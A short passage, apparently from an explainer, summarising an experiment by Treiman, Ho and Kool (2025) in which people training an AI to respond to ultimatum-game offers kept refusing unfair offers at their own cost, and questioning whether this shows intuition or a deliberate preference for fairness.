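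The same team has since run an experiment in which fairness could cost trainers more money. In the experiments so far, the AI was learning to make offers, so trainers who refused bad ones could hope to improve it. In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) instead told people that the AI would learn how to respond to offers, which they or other participants would make in a later session. People who expect to make those offers should want the AI to accept almost anything. If it learns to accept $1 out of $10, they can keep $9, but if it holds out for $4, they can keep only $6. Accepting unfair offers during training would therefore earn them more money both immediately and in the later session.

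Across three experiments, people refused unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues conclude that people rely more on intuition than on deliberate calculation when they train an AI. This is plausible, but someone who had thought it through and cared more about fairness than about a few cents would also have refused, so the refusals alone don't show how much people deliberated.
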